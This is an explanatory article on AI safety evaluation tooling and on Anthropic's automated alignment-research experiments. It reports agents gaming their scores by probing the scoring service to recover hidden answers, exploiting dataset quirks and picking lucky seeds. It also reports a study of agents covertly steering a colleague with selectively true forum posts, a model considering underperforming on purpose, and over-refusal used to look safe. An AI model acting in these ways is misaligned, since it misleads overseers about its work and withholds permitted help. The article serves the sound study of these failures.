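Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, helps with an earlier step, deciding exactly what to look for. It turns a loose description of a behaviour into a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript contains it. This is hard because people disagree even about what counts as sycophancy, as a speaker notes in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Docent now also works from an analysis plan that combines database queries with reading steps. In one example from Transluce, it first checks each transcript for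 whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why, then groups the answers by cause. The researcher can open the plan and trace a claim in the final report back to the runs behind it.

CAISI built its own tool to look for cheating in transcripts, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three models receive the transcript, a rubric and the intended solution to the task. Each gives a confidence from 1 to 10 and cites message numbers. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

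These tools read existing logs, while Anthropic's Petri also produces new ones. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing a situation to explore. One model, the auditor, acts out the situation with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcript for signs of misaligned behaviour such as deception. In Petri's first release, in October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions and found deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. A low score can mean that the model behaved well or that the auditor never put it in a tempting situation, so the transcripts are still worth reading.

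A model may also behave differently if it notices it is being tested. Petri 3.0, from May 2026, addresses this with an add-on called Dish, which can run the tests with the system prompt and surrounding software of a real product. Anthropic also connected Petri to Bloom, which tests one chosen behaviour in depth, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs.

### Twenty million tokens

Suppose a team has 500 transcripts of 40,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. A context window of one million tokens would hold 25 of these transcripts, and real ones can be much longer.

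A model can still read all 500 transcripts, one at a time. At the 2025 prices in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the input for one pass would have cost $25 with GPT-5 and $300 with Claude Opus 4.1. Three readers would triple the work, and every change to the rubric requires another pass. But a model that reads each transcript separately can't see patterns across them, such as the most common cause of failure. To find these patterns, the team has to sample, search or summarise in stages, and each method can lose information.

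Reading a random sample of 50 of the 500 transcripts costs a tenth as much as reading them all and gives a fair picture of common behaviour, but it is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If five of the 500 contain a lie, there is a 59% chance that the sample contains none of them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK institute, CAISI, METR and others, suggests choosing some transcripts deliberately. Good candidates include runs that hit a limit and successful runs that were suspiciously short. Such a sample finds more problems, but the team can't use it directly to estimate how common they are.

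Keyword search can cover every log using almost no compute, but it finds only the wording someone thought to search for. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in a cybersecurity test by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few refusals but missed others, because different models refused in different words.

In staged summarising, one model writes a short report on each transcript and another reads the reports. At 200 tokens each, 500 reports come to 100,000 tokens, which fit in one context window. The second model has only the reports to work from. If the first model was asked about refusals, its reports may all omit lies about test results, however often those occurred in the transcripts. Transluce notes that each step in Docent can cite only the material it received directly. A final step that receives only summaries therefore can't cite the original messages.

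Very long transcripts may need splitting too. Dubois and colleagues recommend this because models tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text. But a model that reads one segment at a time can miss an agent promising something in message 12 and doing the opposite in message 300. Since March 2026, Scout has been able to split transcripts automatically and merge the results by majority vote or with a language model, according to Meridian Labs (2026). A majority vote would miss cheating that appears in only one of five segments, so a single "yes" should be enough when the question is whether the agent cheated.

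### Scores that changed after someone read the logs

τ-Bench Airline is a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. Its strictest common score is the share of tasks an agent can be expected to solve five times out of five. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from 13 models, with help from AI readers, and concluded that 25 of the tasks were faulty. In some, the answer key contradicted the airline's written policy. Others had ambiguous instructions or errors in the database or scoring. Without these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents must have scored below 2% on the faulty ones. The AI readers examined only failed runs, which made them better at finding reasons to raise the scores than reasons to lower them.

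Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the same logs showed a difference that the scores didn't. In 13 sound tasks, the customer pressed for something that the policy forbids, and GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone choosing between the two models would want to know this.

Other logs showed that scores were too high. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that one agent's prompt included examples from the benchmark it was taking, and dropped all of that agent's results. It also found eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of questions that require web research, in which agents had located the benchmark's answers online.

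Safety tests can go wrong in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in which the UK institute had underestimated what models could do because the scoring counted refusals as failures. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages displayed a folder name containing the word "benchmark", which could reveal to the model that it was being tested. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Scores can also omit relevant reasoning. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on purpose but then answered honestly, which earns the same score as answering honestly without considering it.

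### AI readers compared with people

Researchers check an AI reader by comparing its labels with human labels. Recall is the share of true cases that the reader finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Kirgis and colleagues compared two models with their own list of 25 faulty tasks:

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks found | Sound tasks wrongly flagged | Recall | Precision |
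|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 92% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 96% | 73% |

The models missed little but raised many false alarms. Even these figures may overstate their accuracy, because Kirgis and colleagues made their own list after seeing the models' first results. But some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements. A separate team at Amazon had checked the same benchmark by hand and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 40.

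Dubois and colleagues report a much better result for refusals. Their scanner put 99.0% of 400 transcripts in the correct one of four categories. A refusal is usually visible in the text, whereas finding a faulty task requires comparing a policy, a database and an answer key. One of the researchers supplied the labels. The team also adjusted the definition of one category after looking at the results, so a fresh set of transcripts would give a more reliable figure.

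Some checks show how many of a tool's flags were wrong but not how many cases it missed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used Docent to read 1,634 transcripts, then examined a sample of those Docent had flagged. Dubois and colleagues advise reading some unflagged transcripts as well.

Citations make this checking faster. Dubois and colleagues found that readers sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and that requiring citations makes this less common. But a citation can't prove that something never happened, so a reader's "no" is harder to check than its "yes".

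### Rare behaviour in large collections

Even when a reader has good error rates, most of its flags can be wrong if the behavior it looks for is rare. For example, if 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain deception, a reader that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce 90 correct flags and 495 false ones.

| | Deception | No deception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
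| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, a precision of about 15%. The same reader would have a precision of about 95% on a validation set where half of the transcripts contain deception. Researchers often balance their validation sets this way to get enough true cases to study, but that precision does not carry over to a collection where the behaviour is rare.

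An agent that only counted the flags would report deception in 5.85% of the transcripts, almost six times the true rate. The agent can correct this if it knows the reader's error rates. If *p* is the true share, the reader flags 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) of the collection, and setting this equal to 0.0585 gives the correct value, *p* = 0.01. But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. A team that estimated the 5% from 400 harmless transcripts would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. If its estimate were 3%, the corrected share would be just over 3%, and if it were 7%, the corrected share would be zero.

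Counting only the cases that two readers both flag can reduce false alarms. If the readers had these error rates and made their mistakes independently, both would flag 81 true cases and only about 25 others, but they would miss nine more true cases than a single reader. Real readers may share mistakes. In the τ-Bench comparison, GPT-5 also flagged at least six of the nine sound tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged, whereas independent errors would have led it to flag about four.

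How much checking a team needs depends on what it wants to claim. A few confirmed transcripts are enough to show that a model sometimes deceives, and people can find them by reading the 585 flagged transcripts. To claim that the model never deceives, the team also has to account for the ten cases among the 9,415 unflagged transcripts. Someone who read 300 unflagged transcripts at random would have a 72% chance of finding none of the ten.

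## Anthropic's nine-agent experiment on weak-to-strong supervision

All of this checking relies on people being able to recognise mistakes, so it may stop working once models are much more capable than their supervisors. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, nine copies of Claude worked on a small-scale version of this problem. Their task was to find better ways to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one.

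### Learning from a weaker teacher

Suppose a future model writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run, so they could not give the model dependable feedback in training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this with existing models by letting a weak model stand in for the human supervisor. The procedure has three steps, which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also follows:

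1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers. This weak teacher then labels a new set of examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. They train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its performance is called the strong ceiling.

The student could learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because a large model has often already picked up the relevant knowledge and the labels only have to bring it out. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two. It closed nearly 80% of the gap when an extra training term strengthened its confidence in its own predictions. The results were much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

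The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

```
PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)
```

For example, suppose the teacher picks the better of two replies 60% of the time and the strong ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher's labels and reaches 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0. A narrow gap between the teacher and the ceiling makes the score noisy. One percentage point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 when the ceiling is 80%, but by 0.25 when it is 64%.

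A high PGR is only indirect evidence about supervising superhuman models. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, so they may copy their supervisors' errors more easily than today's student models copy a small model's errors. Current models were also trained on a lot of text by people who do these tasks well, which may make their knowledge easier to bring out than superhuman knowledge would be. Nobody can calculate the strong ceiling for a task whose correct answers are unknown.

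### A workspace for nine agents

Wen and colleagues chose two small open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, partly because each training run took less than two hours. They prepared three two-answer tasks: choosing the better of two chat replies, judging whether a maths solution is correct, and judging whether code is correct. Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and another that differed from it. For coding, the second set contained harder problems.

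The agents developed their methods on the chat task. Wen and colleagues kept maths and coding for later tests because agents had found ways to solve those tasks without learning anything from the teacher.

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 in its own sandbox, with:

- helper functions for training and running models, and working code for the published methods that Wen and colleagues had already tried;
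- a remote scoring service, which received an agent's predictions and returned a PGR;
- a forum where the agents posted findings and read each other's;
- a store where they could upload their code and download other agents' code.

Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the sandboxes and kept them in the scoring service on a separate machine. They also kept the important logs, including the forum and the stored code, outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident. The researchers started experiments and followed them on a dashboard.

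### From 0.23 to 0.97

Before the agents started, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result on the chat task was a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. With the accuracies in the example above, those scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

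The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They started from the researchers' code, spent far more hours on the problem, and were free to invent methods, while the two researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also request as many scores as they liked, so their 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test data and is probably a little too high.

Many of the successful methods were ways of deciding which of the teacher's labels to trust. One simple method, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, and then on all of them in smaller steps. Another, which scored 0.78, corrected the labels. It gave the untrained student each question in several wordings, with the two replies in both orders, and used the student's answers to estimate which labels were likely to be wrong. It then trained the student on the corrected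 labels and used the improved student to correct them again.

A third method, which scored 0.93, needed no labels in its final stage. It made small random changes to the student and favoured those that made the student's answers more confident and more consistent when the two replies swapped places.

Wen and colleagues worried that agents would raise the score by piling up tricks that only worked together on this dataset. They measured the complexity of the methods by code length and Claude's own ratings. Complexity increased at first, then hardly changed while the scores kept rising.

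Tests on other data are better evidence that the methods work. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to the maths and coding tasks, changing only their settings. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the untrained student's guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

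The researchers also tried the label-correction method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. Claude's score on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the replies in the production data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they made it answer A or B immediately, without reasoning. Anthropic describes this method in its announcement as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues list it with a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 apparently did not get a production trial.

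These results fit Anthropic's explanation that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with. A method developed this way needs new tests before anyone relies on it elsewhere. Anthropic suggests having agents work on several datasets from the start, which would make tricks that work on only one dataset less rewarding.

### Starting directions, workflows and shared findings

Wen and colleagues also drew lessons about how to organise a team of agents. They tested the value of different starting directions in a full-size experiment. Their other lessons, which they call preliminary and give no figures for, come from development runs.

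In the main experiment, each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine agents received no suggestions. It progressed more slowly and ended at a little under 0.69, almost triple the human baseline.

The agents without suggestions soon converged on a few ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To measure this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, then calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix, a standard measure of variety. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work on the same family and log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if each works on a different one. Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without suggestions but not in the team with them.

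There was only one team of each kind, and the agents within a team read each other's posts, so the comparison is closer to two cases than eighteen. Some of the difference in scores may be luck. The convergence is easy to believe, because nine copies of one model are likely to start with similar ideas.

More detailed suggestions made things worse. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, the pool again leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded well-founded did not work. Agents that had to carry them out kept using computing time on them after the first bad results, when they could have tried something else.

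Prescribing a workflow had a similar effect. Wen and colleagues tried a fixed sequence in which the agent proposed an idea, planned it, wrote the code, did a quick check, ran the full training and analysed the results, but agents did better without it. If an idea depended on an untested assumption, the sequence still made the agent go through a full training run, whereas an agent without the sequence would first test the assumption with a small experiment.

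This doesn't rule out instruction files such as the PROGRAM.md in the Quran recitation project. A team can set fixed rules for record-keeping and scoring and still let the agent decide which experiment to run next.

Wen and colleagues also prefer agents to evolutionary search, which keeps and varies ideas according to their scores. Such a search uses only the scores, so it may drop a whole line of research if unstable training caused a bad one. An agent can find the instability in the training log, change a setting and try again, but only if the log contains more than the final score.

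For sharing findings, they tried three designs:

| Design | How an agent finds earlier results |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | It sends search terms to a remote database |
| Search tool | It queries the database through a tool meant for deeper searches |
| Local copies | It browses all findings as files in its own sandbox |

Local copies worked best. In principle, the search tool allowed more thorough searches, but agents still sent it short, keyword-like queries. With the files in its sandbox, an agent could come across a useful result it would not have known to search for. Local copies of a research team's old notes and failed runs should help in the same way, as long as there are few enough for an agent to browse.

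### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also raised their scores in ways unrelated to learning from a weak teacher. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student choose it every time. On the coding task, agents ran the code against tests to see whether it worked. Wen and colleagues had collected the code from many models so that no single model's style would reveal which answers were correct, but agents grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.

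Keeping the answers on another machine did not fully protect them. Every score depends on the hidden answers, so an agent can learn something about them by changing a prediction and checking whether the score rises. Agents used this method to recover the answers to the few test items they were least sure about.

Choosing lucky seeds is harder to recognise as cheating, because an agent that reports only its best result is still reporting a real score. The same training method gives slightly different results with different random seeds. If chance alone moved the PGR with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 runs would score, on average, about 0.09 above the method's true mean. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, picked the best one, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

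Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed these hacks only when the limit was very low, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same hacks. A very low limit would also remove most of the feedback the agents need to improve their methods.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks. When the researchers changed the environment to block some of them, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the hacked entries it detected, so the reported results should be free of the known hacks, but no one can be sure it found them all.

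The hacked methods passed the second test sets on maths and coding because the patterns that agents exploited were also present in that data, which was supposed to be different. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing finished methods on entirely new datasets, as they did with maths and coding. Burns and colleagues took a similar precaution in 2023. They checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks from these checks.

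### Whether evaluation becomes the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Researchers would spend their time finding data and metrics that agents can hill-climb on without overfitting (learning the quirks of the test instead of the skill it is meant to measure), and agents would do most of the other work.

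A common objection is that models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. Anthropic replies that agents may make up for this by testing a large number of ideas. Several of the agents' successes came from directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. The researchers also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with those methods themselves.

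The experiment supports this conclusion for problems with a clear score. Even here, people got the design of the evaluation wrong, despite putting substantial effort into making the tasks hard to hack. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the rest of alignment research, because Anthropic chose the problem for being unusually well suited to automation and calls most alignment problems much less neat. Anthropic has since extended the approach to agents that train models against one alignment failure at a time, again using benchmarks to score the results. Where there is no agreed score, proposing a good experiment is hard to separate from evaluating it, and ideas that are easy to generate may only add to the work of judging them.

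The agents' methods may also become harder to check. So far they have used familiar signals, such as a model's confidence or consistency. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that people can't easily verify, which they call "alien science". They suggest training agents to make their work easier to understand. Nobody tested this in the experiment, and because a clear explanation can still be wrong, it would need its own evaluation.

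They also claim that automated research preserves the dead ends that papers leave out, because the agents' logs include every failed idea and bad setting by default. Developers could use these logs to train future agents.

Some of the recorded failures may not carry over to larger models. Reinforcement learning methods, in which a model learns from rewards, mostly failed in this experiment, but Wen and colleagues think the models may have been too small.

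### Influence through the forum

A shared forum lets agents build on each other's results, but it also lets one agent steer another. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Inter-Agent Influence*, using a simplified copy of Wen and colleagues' environment. Two agents, each with its own research direction, took turns for up to 16 sessions. In some runs, one agent also had a secret goal of making the other abandon its direction for a particular alternative.

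The agent with the secret goal could not message the other agent directly. It could only choose what to investigate, what to post on the forum and how to present it. It was told not to make up facts. Some of these agents had to find their own strategy, and others were given a list of tactics, such as presenting the alternative as the natural next step or repeating the same interpretation in several posts.

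In one scenario, the target was working on a label-correction method much like the one that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, and had a promising but noisy early result. The other agent's task was to make that result look too weak to pursue. It could do so with true statements, because the scores were noisy.

A language model then read the target's work and rated how far it had moved towards the alternative, on a scale from 0 to 1. Smith and colleagues counted a rating of at least 0.5 as a pivot. Pivots were uncommon without a secret goal, at 0% to 16% depending on the pair of models. Over 5,787 runs, the secret goal raised the rate by 21.36 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant in 12 of the 23 pairs of models, and no pair showed a significant decrease.

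The results depended heavily on which model was trying to influence the other. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to redirect a copy of itself, the pivot rate rose by more than 62 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast also had large effects on at least two of the three target models. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini had little or no detectable effect. Some of them may have been less willing to pursue the goal rather than less able, and the pivot rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

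The study measures what agents can do when told to influence a colleague, so it doesn't show that the nine agents in the original experiment did so. The pivot ratings also call for caution because they came from a single small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and humans checked the study's graders in its other four environments but not in this one. The scoring service returned stored results, so the pivot rate does not show whether the redirected research would have produced worse methods.

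Real projects would also involve more agents and longer runs. In a pilot with one pair of models, the target pivoted in 3 of 15 runs with 8 sessions, 64% of 207 runs with 16 sessions, and all 3 runs with 64 sessions. Three runs are too few to establish a rate, but the trend suggests that an agent could have more influence in a project that lasts for days.

This kind of influence is hard to prevent because agents share findings so that others will change course when something better turns up. Checking facts helps little, because Smith and colleagues found few fabrications in these runs, and a misleading post can consist entirely of true results, each with a link to the run that produced it. To notice what an agent left out, a reader has to compare its posts with everything it ran. People can do this because Wen and colleagues keep logs outside the sandboxes. Other agents could do it too if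 they received the full list of runs and scores along with the posts.

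## Anthropic's automated post-training: methods written down before results

Agents' reports are easier to check if the agents have to describe a method before they know how well it works. Anthropic built this rule into a system it published in August 2026, in which teams of agents trained models to stop misbehaving in ten known ways. This is post-training, in which developers shape how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe the system in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a revision of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* from the same month.

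### One round of work

For each failure, four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, called librarians, first search the web and write a shared survey of earlier research. One covers safety training in general, another the failure itself, and a third its causes and how to measure it, while the fourth covers recent related work. Each entry briefly describes a method's main idea, when it should help, and the steps and settings for repeating it.

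Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then work on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stop rising. Each agent repeats the same steps:

1. It reads a briefing, the survey, its own memory file and a leaderboard of all methods so far, and searches the web.
2. It ranks a few possible methods and writes a "mini-paper" about its first choice.
3. It submits its code, which two AI monitors check.
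4. It trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator tests the trained model and returns the scores.
6. The result goes to a shared forum with a copy of the code, and the next round begins in a new session.

The agents may use almost any training technique, but they may not copy behaviour from themselves or another stronger model. Without this rule, an agent could write a thousand well-behaved answers and train the small model to imitate them.

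### The briefing as specification

The briefing tells the agent what to fix and how the evaluator will measure success. The one for hallucination, in which a model makes claims that its source does not support, looks roughly like this in shortened form:

```
FAILURE     The model adds claims that the document does not support,
            or drops a correct verdict under pressure.
SCORE       Geometric mean of the benchmarks, so the weakest one decides.
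            Refusing or hedging earns nothing.
BENCHMARKS  RAGTruth: baseline 0.577. Hint: use only facts in the passage.
            (and the others, in the same form)
HELD-OUT    Another benchmark will test whether the method generalises.
RULES       No benchmark data. No training data from larger models.
            One model per round, within the computing budget.
```

The line about refusing is there because a model that never answers also never hallucinates. The briefing names the benchmarks because human researchers would also know what they were trying to improve. Agents never see the test questions, though, and they know that a held-out benchmark exists but not which one.

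### Mini-papers frozen before results

A mini-paper has a title, an abstract, a motivation, at least five references, the training method, the data, the settings, and a declaration that the agent followed the rules. It contains no results, because the agent writes it before training.

Chen and colleagues give an example for sycophancy. The small model answers a question, a scripted user objects, and the same model then writes two replies, one that keeps the answer and one that gives in. Training makes the first reply more likely and the second less likely, using a standard formula called direct preference optimization:

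```
loss = −log σ( β·log[p(keeps)/p₀(keeps)] − β·log[p(gives in)/p₀(gives in)] ),   β = 0.1
```

Here *p* is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, *p₀* is the probability it assigned before training, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours keeping its answer more. A reader can check the code against a description this exact.

The system freezes the mini-paper under a permanent identifier before any results exist. It later posts the same text with the score, so the agent cannot invent a new rationale to fit the result. Researchers in medicine and psychology register their hypotheses in advance for the same reason.

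Freezing the text has limits. A mini-paper explains why a method should work but predicts no score, so few results could contradict it. Freezing the text also doesn't correct for selection between methods. Someone who reads only the winning mini-paper is reading about the best of roughly 150 attempts and needs the leaderboard to see the others.

The uniform format also makes a large body of work searchable. The agents wrote 1,601 mini-papers, and a simple program could extract the training set size from 1,449 of them. In seven of the ten failures, training set size had almost no relation to the score. However, the agents reported these sizes themselves, and the code may have loaded a different amount of data.

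### Checking the code against the description

The first monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, approves the code only if it uses no benchmark data, no data from the agent or a frontier model, and no larger model to generate data. The second compares the code with the mini-paper and rejects the method if the two differ in any important way, or if the mini-paper omits something needed to repeat the run, such as a training setting.

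Approval covers only that exact version of the code. If the agent edits it, the monitors have to approve it again, because the evaluator scores only approved code. Each score is therefore tied to a description and a version of the code that were fixed before anyone knew the score. Liu and colleagues' Agent-Native Research Artifact has no such safeguard against a link to the wrong log.

The first monitor runs on the same model as the agents, so it may miss the same problems they do. An accurate description can also be hard to assess. For example, the winning method for deception combines six kinds of training example, and a person would need a lot of time to work out which ones matter.

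### A memory file between sessions

Every round starts in a new session, so the agent's context window does not fill up with two days of old messages. The agent instead keeps a file of what it has tried and how each attempt scored, and it can read the other four agents' results on the forum. Chen and colleagues did not test the system without the memory file, so we don't know how much the file helps.

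### Why one weak benchmark sinks the score

Each failure has three to five benchmarks for hill-climbing. For each one, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method has closed:

```
closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)
```

For example, raising the RAGTruth score from 0.577 to 0.789 closes half the gap. The evaluator then combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* values and takes the *n*th root:

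| Gap closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 80%, 80%, 5% | 55% | 32% |
| 80%, 80%, 0% | 53% | 0% |

A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the others. In one test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted agents to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The best method closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.1% on another, and its overall score was 4.5%.

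The evaluator also rejects methods that clearly damage the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

### Results on ten failures

The table shows the best accepted method for each failure and, for the seven failures that human researchers also worked on, the best human idea.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by agents | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
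| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in documents or tool output | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal data it should not | 57% | – |
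| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

In Anthropic's detailed results for these fixes, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the model trained against reward hacking lost 10 points in mathematics. Anthropic nevertheless writes in its public summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The methods passed the capability check because each test has only 200 or 300 questions, so the check usually catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the falls in instruction-following could be chance, but falls in all ten cases very probably reflect a real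 decline.

### Whether the improvements carry over

On all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best held-out score for further tests. It still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and it beat the untrained model in almost every audit with Petri, where one AI model invents scenarios and another scores the transcripts.

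The audits are the strongest of these tests, because nobody used them to choose the methods. They also show how far a benchmark score can differ from behaviour in new situations. Petri scores run from 1 (safest) to 10. In three-turn conversations, the winning method for prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, closing 86% of the gap to the safest score. The winning method for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the gap, although it had closed 82% on the benchmarks.

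For these two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard. On prompt injection, a method from the middle gave 6.2 points of improvement, compared with the winner's 6.6. On deception, a mid-ranked method did about as well as the winner. Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top raised benchmark scores but hardly changed behaviour in the audits. Perhaps the methods had already gained all they could from the benchmarks, or the small models could not get much safer in 30 minutes of training. Four audited methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

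Using several benchmarks seems to matter. When a team hill-climbed on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third. The same method closed 69.4% on the usual held-out benchmark, so that test alone would not have shown how narrow the fix was.

Two more teams, of 12 agents each, spent a week training models with 32 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to fix ten failures at once, using Petri to score the results. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. The agents also found that an easier way to make a model look safe was to have it refuse more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this and added a check for it, without which a model that over-refused would have won. Over-refusal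 played a part in 69 of the 73 rejections. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100 on a combined measure, while the best rejected one scored 48.0.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

For the human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours per idea. They could use AI tools to search for papers and write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained it with three random seeds.

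The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, but the researchers submitted a written proposal and never saw a score, while the agents could adjust their methods after every result. The agents' best score is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Noise of that size could explain much of the 14-point lead on deception, but not the 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

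On deception, Anthropic compares an average of 85% for the agents with 20% for the researchers. This makes the difference look larger, because the 85% averages the best methods from several runs while the 20% averages all six human ideas. The best human idea closed 68%, and it used the same central mechanism as the agents' winning method, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

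The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. This average includes reward hacking, where every human idea scored zero, so the agents' first valid method beat them. On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero and passed the capability check, the agents took 8.6 hours.

Chen and colleagues also compare costs, putting an agent at $4 an hour in model use and a researcher at $150 an hour. But five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computing for training, which is close to the $1,200 cost of eight hours of a researcher's time. A team therefore gets a whole search for about what it would pay a researcher to work on one idea, which is still a large advantage.

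Chen and colleagues see this as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They do not treat it as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would give researchers the same evaluator, or count only each agent's first method.

They also ran 30 teams that started from a human idea and 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. In another test, on jailbreaks, giving each of the five agents a different human idea did not raise the scores. It made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety was gone within about 20 attempts, and by the second half of the search most methods belonged to one family. Different starting directions had seemed to help much more in Wen and colleagues' nine-agent experiment, but that experiment had one team of each kind,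 while the jailbreak test had seven of each. Wen and colleagues also gave their agents vague hints instead of complete proposals. All 60 teams in the first comparison read a survey of earlier research before starting, so their similar scores do not show that agents can do without human ideas.

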